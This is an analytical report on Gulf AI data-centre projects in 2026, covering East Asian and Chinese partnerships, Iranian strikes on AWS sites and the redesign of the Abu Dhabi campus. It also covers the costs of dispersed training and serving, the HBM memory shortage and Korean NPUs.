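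SoftBank was probably included in Stargate UAE because of its earlier partnerships. It had managed Saudi and Emirati money in its first Vision Fund, and in January 2025 it joined OpenAI, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX in the original Stargate company, which plans to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. SoftBank took responsibility for raising that company's debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Its role in the American project was much clearer than its role in Abu Dhabi. No Japanese ministry signed up to Stargate UAE, and SoftBank's participation does not oblige anyone to buy Japanese equipment.

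Japan's government has had a chip agreement with the UAE since July 2023. The agreement set up a consultative framework, which METI, Japan's economy and industry ministry, hoped would attract investment from Mubadala in Japanese semiconductors. In January 2026 the two countries were still looking for closer ties in AI. *On AI and tech, Japan seeks to build momentum with UAE* (Combs, 2026) describes a conference in Washington at which a Japanese researcher, Amane Kobayashi, cited SoftBank's work with G42 as an existing partnership. Both countries had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make AI supply chains more secure. Membership may help companies trust one another, but it does not commit them to buying equipment.

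Japan's dealings with Saudi Arabia are at a similarly early stage. Al-Swaha and Japan's digital minister discussed AI and digital government at Davos in January 2026, according to the Saudi technology ministry's *Saudi, Japanese Ministers Explore AI, Digital Government Collaboration* (2026). Bloomberg's *NTT Data Eyes Saudi Data Center Buildout to Capture AI Momentum* (2025) reported that the Japanese company NTT Data was considering building data centres in the kingdom but had made no firm commitment.

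One proposed project would bring Gulf money into Japan. In August 2026 an unnamed source told Bloomberg that Mubadala might lead an investment of up to 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) in a 500-megawatt AI data centre in Akita, a prefecture in northern Japan. It could become the country's largest data centre, according to Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre*. The UAE's ambassador discussed the plan with the governor and the mayor in Akita that month, according to Jiji Press' *UAE Ambassador Visits Akita to Discuss Data Center Plan* (2026).

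Epoch AI's cost figures suggest what the money would buy:

**0.5 gigawatts × $12 billion = $6 billion for land, buildings and utility works**

**0.5 gigawatts × $38 billion = $19 billion with servers and networks**

The reported $6.3 billion is almost exactly enough to build the site without its computers. Mubadala and its co-investors would then be landlords, and a cloud company or AI developer would have to supply about $13 billion of equipment. Construction costs in Japan may differ from Epoch's averages, but not by enough for $6.3 billion to cover the computers as well.

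Akita has advantages over Abu Dhabi for a fund that wants income from AI. Nvidia can ship accelerators to Japan without an American licence, and Emirati ownership of the building would not change that. The site is also thousands of kilometres from Iran's missiles. But the computing power would be under Japanese jurisdiction and would draw on Japan's limited electricity supply, so the investment would do little for the UAE's ambition to become an AI centre.

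### A Taiwanese factory in the Gulf

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had discussed building large chip factories in the UAE. Abu Dhabi would have provided most of the money, and the cost could have exceeded $100 billion. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that TSMC was again considering an advanced plant there and had discussed it with American officials and MGX. The following month TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, denied that the company planned to build in the Middle East and pointed out that it had few customers there.

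A factory would give the UAE advanced chip production on its own territory, which neither GlobalFoundries nor imported accelerators have given it. The practical problems are severe, however. Chipmakers rinse wafers with large volumes of extremely pure water, which the UAE would have to make from desalinated seawater. TSMC would also need thousands of experienced engineers, most of whom live in Taiwan. American officials worried that chips or manufacturing knowledge could reach China. Even if these problems were solved, the processors would still need HBM from South Korea and advanced packaging, most of which takes place in Taiwan.

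Abu Dhabi could pay for the building, but TSMC would risk its most valuable knowledge and its best staff's time, so a factory is much harder to negotiate than a purchase of finished chips. An earlier Saudi attempt also shrank during negotiations. In 2022 the kingdom was considering a $9 billion plant with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn that could have made chips and parts for electric cars, but Foxconn instead became a technology partner in a Saudi car company.

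Taiwan's server makers already have a large indirect role in the Gulf, but their share is hard to measure because public contracts usually name the American supplier and the Gulf buyer. Taiwan has no diplomatic relations with any Gulf state, which rules out a presidential summit or a framework like South Korea's. Its companies seem to do well without either, because the Gulf's American partners need their equipment.

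### Chinese clouds, chips and models

China has the longest record of running computing infrastructure in the Gulf. Alibaba opened a cloud data centre in Dubai in 2016 and added a second in October 2025. Its Saudi joint venture with STC and other local partners opened two data centres in Riyadh in 2022 with an initial investment of about $238 million. Huawei opened its own cloud region in Riyadh in 2023 and promised to invest $400 million over five years. Tencent promised $150 million for a Saudi cloud region in February 2025.

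The three Saudi sums total $788 million, about a tenth of what the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would cost fully equipped. Much of the $788 million pays for ordinary storage and business software. Chinese companies have a growing cloud business in the Gulf, but it is far smaller than the American AI projects.

Chinese companies have had less success selling AI chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand an older Ascend chip, in quantities in the low thousands. Emirati buyers had shown little interest, and talks with the Saudis had not produced a sale.

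Chinese models have spread more easily, because developers can download "open-weight" models and run them on any suitable computer. Aramco installed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its main data centre in 2025. That September, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A few months later, the university replaced it with a version based on its own model. A company that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send data to China, though the model may contain the original developer's censorship or hidden flaws.

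Gulf investors also own stakes in Chinese AI companies. Another Aramco venture fund, Prosperity7, invested in the model developer Zhipu in 2024, several months before the United States put it on a trade blacklist. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in another developer, MiniMax, when MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These funds can profit if Chinese AI companies do well, while other state companies in the Gulf promise the United States they will avoid Chinese hardware.

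The Gulf hosts mostly separate the two supply chains by company and by site. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment, and Humain's chief executive has said the company will not buy it. Only approved providers may use the Abu Dhabi campus, while Alibaba serves its customers from separate buildings in Dubai. A Chinese cloud company can therefore operate in the same country as Nvidia's best accelerators without physical access to them.

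Chinese and American supply chains are less clearly separated among manufacturers and telecommunications companies. Alat, an electronics company owned by the Public Investment Fund, invested $2 billion in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, which agreed to build a factory for computers and servers in Riyadh. Alat's chief executive said in 2024 that American officials had asked the company to keep its Chinese and American supply chains completely separate, and that it would leave China if they required it. But Lenovo sells Nvidia's GB300 racks, so a strict division would have to separate the Chinese and American suppliers of a single product.

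STC is an even harder case because it owns shares in Alibaba's Saudi joint venture, has bought Huawei equipment for its mobile network, and agreed in late 2025 to develop data centres with Humain. Separate buildings and encrypted connections can keep Alibaba's staff away from Humain's accelerators and limit the data exposed through Huawei's network equipment. They offer less protection against employees who move between projects or a customer that rents from both clouds, and American officials would need access to STC's internal records to check for either.

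## 2026: war damage and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Gulf governments had long promoted their countries to technology companies as safe, energy-rich places to build. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, badly damaged the claim of safety. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE in the first days of March. By September, Emirati officials were reportedly planning to spread most of the UAE–US AI Campus across the country, although work on its first two buildings continued.

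### The attacks on Amazon

On 1 March unidentified "objects" hit a data centre in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. The authorities cut power to two clusters of buildings, and AWS thought recovery might take at least a day, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026). Two days later AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. It now expected a long recovery, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

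The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. In April a second group of AWS buildings in Bahrain failed, taking the company's whole Bahrain operation offline. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain sites again, this time with missiles.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it had permanently lost customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE "availability zones" (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Engineers were still working on the other two UAE zones, more than six months after the first strike. AWS said most customers had by then moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

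An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. AWS places the zones of a region far enough apart that a fire or flood should disable only one, but usually within 100 kilometres of each other so data can move quickly between them. An attacker, however, can target several zones. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The Abu Dhabi campus is about 5 kilometres across, so duplicate systems within it would be even easier to hit together.

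### What the UAE may change

In March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared Middle Eastern sites linked to 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets". The list included Oracle and Cisco, both partners in Stargate UAE, according to the Chinese news report *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted. The campus would therefore be at some risk even if Iran aimed only at the base.

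No strike on the campus is publicly known. But DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down damage from Iranian drones. The lack of an official report is therefore fairly weak evidence that the campus was not hit.

Officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The report's six unnamed sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and not all of them described every change.

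| Reported change | Who described it |
|---|---|
| A network of data centres across the UAE instead of one campus | Four unnamed people |
| Interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming | Three unnamed people |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, stored inside mountains | Two unnamed people |
| The first phase to continue, with added protection | Two unnamed people |
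| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling | One unnamed person |
| "Continuous review" of the project's details for security and resilience | G42, on the record |

G42 also said that work was going as planned, and it neither confirmed nor denied the dispersal. Reuters could not find out how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how that plan would affect costs and schedules. The redesign is probably real, given the number and variety of the sources, but it could still change a great deal.

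Underground halls would protect the servers better than the rest of the data centre. The chillers that release the servers' heat, the transformers and the incoming power lines would mostly stay on the surface, where a cheap drone could still hit them and shut the site down without damaging the servers. Backup power and cooling may therefore be the most useful item on the list, though only one person mentioned it.

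Building under mountains has a similar limit. The UAE's mountains are in the north and east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Rock would shield a data centre in Fujairah from above, but the site would be near the country's main oil port outside the Strait of Hormuz, a target Iran has good reason to attack.

### Why training suffers more than serving

Dispersal makes it harder to train a single model on all of the chips. During training, each group of accelerators works on different data and calculates corrections to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The groups then have to combine their corrections before the next step, which on a large cluster typically begins seconds later. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 16 bits per correction, each site would have to send:

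**1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 terabits per step**

This would take 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second, leaving expensive chips idle for much of the time. At 100 terabits per second, it would take 0.16 seconds. A handful of optical fibre pairs can carry that much, though the equipment at each end is costly. By comparison, the 81,000 or more GB300s that fit in 200 megawatts have a combined network bandwidth of about 65,000 terabits per second.

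Distance adds a delay that extra fibre can't remove. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through glass, roughly the distance from the campus to Fujairah, so a message and its reply take at least 2 milliseconds. Chips that split a single calculation may exchange data thousands of times per step, and 3,000 exchanges would add 6 seconds to each step. Engineers would keep that work inside one building and send only the combined corrections between sites.

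Companies already train models across several data centres, as Google did in 2023 with its largest first-generation Gemini model. Researchers have also developed methods that let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its corrections, which greatly reduces the traffic between sites but can make the finished model slightly worse. Dispersal therefore makes training harder, and how much harder depends on the size of each site. If the campus were split into twenty sites of 200 megawatts, each could still train a very large model alone, which would not be possible if it were split into hundreds of small bunkers.

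Serving a finished model to users is much easier to spread across sites. One GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model with plenty of room left for users' requests. Each site can therefore run its own copies, and users won't notice 2 extra milliseconds in an answer that takes several seconds. If a strike disables one site, the operator can send that site's users to the others, if those have spare capacity. To survive the loss of one site, an operator with five equal sites has to keep a fifth of its total capacity free, while an operator with ten needs only a tenth.

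Using more sites reduces the spare capacity needed, but each new site needs its own grid connection, cooling, guards and perhaps interceptors, and any inspectors would have more places to visit.

### The campus in December 2026

Before the war, Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala said that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were already working on the site. By September 2026, Khazna was promising them for the fourth quarter.

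On 8 December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the two buildings were complete. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that commissioning was only just beginning, so it seems doubtful that all 200 megawatts will be serving users by the end of the year. A delay of a few months would still be small for a project of this size in a country under attack.

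The number of chips in the buildings is not public. In May, the UAE announced its first shipments of Nvidia chips under the partnership (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). By July, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 (Just Security, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). A change in American rules that month means G42 no longer has to wait for a licence for each order, but the chips could have gone to other data centres. Commissioning doesn't show how many chips are installed either, because technicians can test power and cooling with large electric heaters instead of computers.

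Power should not be a serious obstacle for the first two buildings. With Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and losses, they need 240 to 280 megawatts, about 5% of what the Barakah nuclear plant can produce. If the planned 5 gigawatts also refers to computing equipment alone, the whole project would need 6 to 7 gigawatts, more than Barakah can produce. The original plan called for nuclear, solar and gas power. Dispersing the campus could ease the strain on any one part of the grid, but it would require more substations and lines, which are hard to protect.

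Khazna is preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper. This seems to conflict with the plan to disperse the campus, partly because reports use "first phase" differently. Some mean the two finished buildings, while Reuters meant the whole 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster. Reuters' sources expected that gigawatt to go ahead at the original site and the other 4 gigawatts to be spread out. If they are right, the next buildings will probably go up beside the first two, and most of the dispersal will come later. Khazna has not publicly confirmed where they will be built.

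In November 2025, Epoch AI found no clear sign of further buildings. It calculated that the gigawatt could be complete by the third quarter of 2027 if eight more buildings were all started that December and each took 18 months. Khazna was only mobilising in December 2026, so the same pace would put completion in mid-2028 at the earliest.

Two other Emirati projects are not good evidence that the dispersal has begun. Khazna planned its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman before the war and is about to hand it over. The 200-megawatt campus described in MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) is a project of a different company, Centix Global AI.

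### The price of building in a war zone

Before the war, developers in the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with two years in the United States, according to Just Security. A delay of more than two months therefore removes the UAE's advantage in speed. In Just Security's model, a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs and a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost would together probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

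Walls and shielding for servers add 5% to 7% to costs, according to an Integrated Security Systems estimate cited by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The company sells blast-proof panels, and its estimate does not appear to cover air defence. As a rough guide to scale, a project the size of the first 200 megawatts would cost $7.6 billion fully equipped, based on Epoch AI's cost figures.

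| Effect of the war | Added cost for 200 megawatts |
|---|---|
| Construction costs up 10% | $240 million |
| War insurance at 0.5% | $38 million a year |
| Walls and shielding, as a share of building costs | $120–170 million |
| Walls and shielding, as a share of all costs | $380–530 million |
| Six months' delay, with the computers already bought | About $520 million |

The last figure assumes that $5.2 billion of servers and networks lose their value evenly over five years. An owner can avoid much of that loss by ordering chips later, but then risks having a finished building with nothing in it.

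Local investors are undeterred by these risks, while some international investors are waiting, according to an adviser to data-centre operators quoted by Fattah and colleagues. MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, the same month that Iran hit Bahrain again. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, argues against moving AI work out of the region. Khazna said that it had seen no slowdown in demand, but it sells space in its buildings and so has a commercial interest in saying this.

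Whether American cloud companies sign long contracts for the dispersed sites will be more telling. So far they have made a few commitments in Saudi Arabia, where Amazon will offer up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity by 2028. The fighting has also reached Saudi Arabia. In December the owner of Riyadh's Kingdom Centre tower ordered repairs after a strike by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, according to a MEED headline.

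### Korean builders and Emirati oil

The effect on East Asian companies depends on what they sell. A delay in Abu Dhabi would do little harm to Samsung and SK hynix, because Nvidia can sell the accelerators that contain their memory to someone else. A Korean builder would have to send crews for a year or more to a site near an air base that Iran has attacked. It would also need insurance for those crews and for equipment passing through Gulf ports, where air strikes have disrupted traffic. Khazna and its partners added protection for workers at the height of the fighting, but they have not published the details, which any Korean contractor would want to see before bidding.

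Financing may be less of a problem if the Emirati side pays for construction, as it mostly did at Barakah and as G42 has said it will do at the campus. A Korean company that was paid as it completed each stage would risk much less than one that owned part of a data centre, so the war makes ordinary construction contracts more attractive than the jointly run sites that the two presidents proposed in 2025.

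The redesign could also give Korean companies more to sell, because smaller sites with duplicated systems need more batteries, transformers and cooling equipment per megawatt. At Epoch AI's rate, land, buildings and utility works for the remaining 4 gigawatts would cost about $48 billion before any extra protection. South Korea also makes air-defence missiles, and in 2022 the UAE agreed to buy about $3.5 billion of them. Korean officials could now reasonably offer defence and data-centre equipment together, although no such deal is publicly known.

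Some Emirati money may go to East Asia instead. Soon after the first strikes, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors expected the UAE to look abroad for data-centre sites. Mubadala's possible investment in Akita would fit that prediction, though the fund might have considered Japan even without the war.

The war also made the UAE more important to South Korea as an oil supplier. Much of South Korea's crude normally comes through the Strait of Hormuz, but the UAE can pipe some of its oil to Fujairah, where tankers can load without passing through the strait. The Korea Herald gives no volumes for the priority deliveries in March, so their value is hard to estimate, but they give Seoul a strong reason to stay close to Abu Dhabi even if the AI projects produce nothing for years. Lee has limited what South Korea will do in return,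 insisting on "no war involvement" in any military role it takes on at Hormuz.

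## 2026: memory shortages and Korean-designed AI chips

SK hynix and Samsung earned more than four fifths of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026. Accelerator makers such as Nvidia buy most of the memory, so good relations with Seoul probably won't bring a Gulf government many more AI chips. A Gulf company can order South Korean neural processing units (NPUs) directly from their designers, but the designers still make them in small numbers.

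### How memory makers sell HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. The manufacturer thins finished DRAM chips, runs thousands of vertical connections through them and bonds 8 or 12 of them into a stack. This takes months, and one bad chip or joint can ruin the stack. A bad stack can also ruin the much more expensive processor beside it, because the two are very hard to separate once mounted.

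Accelerator makers therefore test each new type of HBM with their own processors before ordering it in volume, a process called qualification. In June TrendForce said that SK hynix, the market leader, had trouble with the timing of data signals in HBM4, the newest generation. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* that the problem delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Meanwhile, SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary memory.

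Buyers reserve HBM well in advance. By late October SK hynix had settled its 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers. It has also signed supply agreements with 14 large customers, including the biggest cloud companies. These usually run for five years, set a price range and require a deposit, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

A data-centre owner such as G42 has little reason to buy memory stacks separately, because it can't add them to an accelerator. It buys finished servers, and the accelerator maker strongly influences which customers get them first. Some AI developers, however, approach memory makers directly. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in July that OpenAI had urged SK to supply it directly, and Anthropic's chief executive said that the company had signed supply deals with both Samsung and SK hynix, according to Gulf Times' *Samsung, SK Group seal $950bn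 deals as Korea hosts AI powers* (2026). Direct supply is most useful to companies that have their own accelerators made, and no Gulf company is publicly known to be doing that on a large scale.

### Shares, prices and the size of the shortage

| Maker | Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Revenue from all DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | $55.3 billion | 28.7% |
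| Samsung | 33% | $72.8 billion | 37.8% |
| Micron | 18% | $39.8 billion | 20.6% |

*Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research for the HBM shares. SK hynix's share was 64% a year earlier. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against SK hynix's $7.6 billion.

These estimates are rough. Bernstein works from export statistics for the regions where Samsung and SK hynix make HBM. Its growth rates imply that Samsung nearly matched SK hynix in the second quarter, at $6.5 billion against $6.8 billion, while Counterpoint put SK hynix far ahead. Bernstein and Counterpoint agree that Samsung is catching up, which should help accelerator buyers everywhere because Nvidia gets more memory when it has two strong suppliers.

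SK hynix and Samsung do not publish prices per HBM stack. TrendForce expected contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*. Long-term agreements limit the increase by capping prices for about half of all purchases. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that total DRAM revenue exceeded $192 billion in the third quarter, up 24.5% from the previous quarter.

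Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it now competes with HBM for factory space. SK hynix's finance chief said that next year's higher HBM4 prices would significantly narrow the profitability gap between the two (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료"*). Since higher HBM prices would narrow the gap, ordinary DRAM must currently be more profitable. A buyer that wants more HBM therefore has to outbid server and phone makers as well as other AI companies.

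In October, SK hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" until 2029. Both statements may overstate the shortage, because buyers often ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of it, and the sold-out claim includes deals still under negotiation. Signed agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

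The company's profits are stronger evidence. According to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter, a margin of 80%, and expects the shortage to last through 2030. Accelerator makers are also trying to stretch the supply. Nvidia has reportedly considered using memory stacks of 8 chips instead of 12, which would let it build more accelerators from the same amount of memory. Each accelerator would have less memory, though denser chips could make up much of the difference.

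### South Korea's plans to make more

On 29 June President Lee announced several chip and AI projects. Samsung, SK hynix and their suppliers would spend about 800 trillion won ($518 billion) over several years. Samsung and SK hynix would each build two chipmaking sites in the south-west, which has spare electricity. Another 81 trillion won would go to a packaging complex in the Chungcheong region, closer to Seoul. *كوريا الجنوبية تستثمر 576 مليار دولار في رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a Reuters report in الإمارات اليوم, put the total at more than $576 billion.

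A month later, The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) gave a figure of more than 4,000 trillion won ($2.73 trillion) for the same three "megaprojects". The larger figure may include existing plans or cover a longer period. Most of the money in either figure is for factories that have not been built yet.

The San Francisco agreements of 24 July dealt with sales. *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026) reports that SK Group signed long-term agreements to supply $750 billion of chips over five years, including a partnership with Nvidia worth more than $500 billion. Samsung signed an MoU with the American chip designer Broadcom for up to $200 billion by 2030, covering memory, chip production and packaging.

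SK's total is large but believable. It comes to $150 billion a year, a little under half of SK hynix's current annual revenue of about $315 billion, which is fairly close to the share of capacity under long-term contract. The Nvidia part is harder to interpret. At more than $100 billion a year, it is over three times Bernstein's estimate of what SK hynix now earns from HBM across all customers, so it must reflect a great deal of expected growth or include ordinary memory and data centres.

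The companies also agreed in San Francisco to pursue joint investment in data centres with 5 gigawatts of capacity and 2 million accelerators. SK Telecom alone plans a 2-gigawatt site, twice the size of Stargate UAE, which would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and is due to come online in 2027. South Korea is therefore beginning to compete with the UAE for AI chips, as well as supplying the memory for them.

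In September Lee told investors in New York that South Korea would double its chip production capacity within five years, according to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to double chip output in 5 yrs* (2026). That would be growth of about 15% a year, while SK hynix expects demand for DRAM to grow by around 25% in 2027. Manufacturers have traditionally closed such gaps by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but SK hynix says that this is getting harder and that building more factories will not automatically increase supply. Even if Lee's plan succeeds, it will do little to help data centres that open before about 2029.

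### The memory in a 200-megawatt site

If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE hold 81,000 to 94,000 GB300 accelerators, the upper figure gives:

**94,000 × 288 gigabytes ≈ 27 million gigabytes**

**27 million gigabytes × 8 ≈ 217 million gigabits**

The San Francisco plan allows 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 200 megawatts would support 80,000 accelerators, which gives a rough check on the number of chips.

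TrendForce forecast in 2025 that manufacturers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. Actual output is not public and could be well above that, which would make the shares below smaller.

| Quantity | GB300 chips | HBM, in millions of gigabytes | Share of forecast 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's authorisation of November 2025 | 35,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 81,000–94,000 | 23–27 | 0.6–0.7% |
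| Reported yearly total for the UAE | 500,000 | 144 | 3.8% |
| Full 5-gigawatt campus | 2.0–2.4 million | 580–680 | 16–18% |

The first phase in Abu Dhabi needs as much HBM as the world produces in two or three days. Bernstein's and Counterpoint's figures together suggest worldwide HBM sales of nearly $80 billion a year, so the site's share would cost around half a billion dollars, about a tenth of its bill for servers and networks. The UAE could pay double for the memory without much trouble. The shortage is more likely to delay deliveries, if Nvidia has too few accelerators and serves larger customers first.

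Filling the full campus in a single year would take roughly 15% to 20% of 2026 output. Spreading the purchases over five years would reduce that to 3% or 4% a year, a large order but probably well below what the biggest American cloud companies buy.

### What an NPU leaves out

An AI model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. A graphics processor can do this and many other jobs, but the circuits that make it flexible use energy. NPU designers leave out much of that flexibility. An NPU's software determines in advance where each number will go, so the chip can keep numbers close to its arithmetic units and reuse them. This saves a lot of power, because fetching a number from memory outside the processor can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

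The approach works best for inference, which means using a finished model to answer questions or recognise images. The operator runs the same few models millions of times, so careful planning is worth the effort. It works less well for training and research, where engineers keep changing the calculations and want software that can handle any of them, which Nvidia has spent almost twenty years building.

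FuriosaAI's main chip, RNGD, uses about 200 watts. The company plans to make 20,000 cards in 2026 and 40,000 to 50,000 in 2027, according to 이 (2026) in *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산*. According to the same article, RNGD produces more than twice as many tokens, the word fragments that language models generate, as foreign graphics processors using the same power, though the article does not name those processors. LG's AI research arm, a customer, reported in 2025 that RNGD produced 2.25 times as much output per watt as its comparison system.

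No independent test comparing a Korean NPU with a GB300 or Vera Rubin rack is publicly known, but the published specifications allow a rough comparison. FuriosaAI's server holds eight RNGD cards and uses about 3 kilowatts.

| Per kilowatt of equipment | GB300 rack | RNGD server |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 154 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes |
| Data read from memory each second | 4.3 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes |
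| 8-bit operations each second | 2,700 trillion | 1,300 trillion |

Memory speed often limits how fast a language model can write an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. The two systems have about the same memory speed, and the GB300 has twice the arithmetic throughput. RNGD might still do better with particular models if its software wastes less time, but these figures make a general twofold advantage over current Nvidia equipment seem unlikely. A twofold advantage over older processors is more plausible. South Korea's government plans to improve K-Perf, its own scheme for verifying NPU performance, according to 윤 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 완성 위한 핵심 기반 마련"*. Published K-Perf results comparing RNGD with a current Nvidia system would be much more useful to a Gulf buyer than another company estimate.

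RNGD's clearest advantage is that it runs in an ordinary building. Fans can cool its servers, and three servers fit within the 10-kilowatt power limit of a common non-AI rack. A ministry or hospital in the Gulf could put them in a data centre it already has, without the liquid cooling that a GB300 rack needs.

The shortage also affects NPUs. TSMC makes RNGD and packages it with HBM from SK hynix. Samsung makes Rebellions' newest data-centre chip, Rebel100, and supplies its HBM. The designers need far less memory than Nvidia, which may make it easier for them to find enough, but they are also much less important customers.

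Some future systems will use both graphics processors and NPUs. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, SK Telecom and Rebellions signed an MoU in November to connect Nvidia's processors with Rebellions' NPUs in SK Telecom's data centres. Graphics processors could handle the heaviest calculations and NPUs some of the routine inference. If this works in South Korea, it would give Rebellions a way into Gulf sites built around Nvidia racks, such as Stargate UAE. The difficult part may be deciding how much technical detail each company has to show the other (권, 2026, *'엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나*).

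### Sales and trials in the Gulf

| Customer or site | Korean chips | What has happened | Known sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | Rebellions | Racks delivered, trials completed | Size not public |
| Aramco Digital | FuriosaAI and Rebellions | Joint trial completed by September 2026 | None reported |
| Water-cleaning robots in the UAE | Rebellions' older Atom chip | Analysis of the robots' video | Size not public |
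| Humain and STC | Rebellions | Talks about a data centre | None |

The trial at Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology business, was the most ambitious. Seven Korean companies supplied chips, cloud software and AI models as one package, under an MoU from February 2026. They first tested whether AI could turn two-dimensional engineering drawings into three-dimensional models. A second stage added messier documents, inference on Korean chips, and security. According to *퓨리오사·리벨리온·업스테이지 뭉쳤다* (장, 2026), the Korean software association that led the group considered the trial a success but gave no speeds, costs or error rates.

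In the more modest Emirati example, the Korean company Ecopeace used Atom chips to analyse video from its robots, according to *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지* (권, 2026). This task suits an NPU because the robots record similar images all day, but it provides little evidence about whether NPUs can serve a large language model to thousands of people.

Abu Dhabi may host more trials. At an Abu Dhabi investment forum in Seoul on 16 September, South Korean and Emirati officials and companies proposed developing AI products in South Korea and testing them in the UAE before selling them elsewhere, 김 (2026) reported in *한국서 개발, UAE서 실증*. This plan is more realistic than the one Seoul promoted at its own forum in May.

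Customers outside the Gulf have so far made larger plans. The Japanese company ai& intends to install more than 100 Rebellions racks in Tokyo, according to 권 (2026) in *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손*. Rebellions is also working on more than 100 racks for a British research cluster, and FuriosaAI plans to put 1,800 cards in a Swedish data centre in 2027 and more than 7,000 later.

These businesses are still young. Rebellions, FuriosaAI and two smaller Korean designers had combined revenue of 43 billion won ($33 million) in 2025, about as much as SK hynix now takes in every hour.

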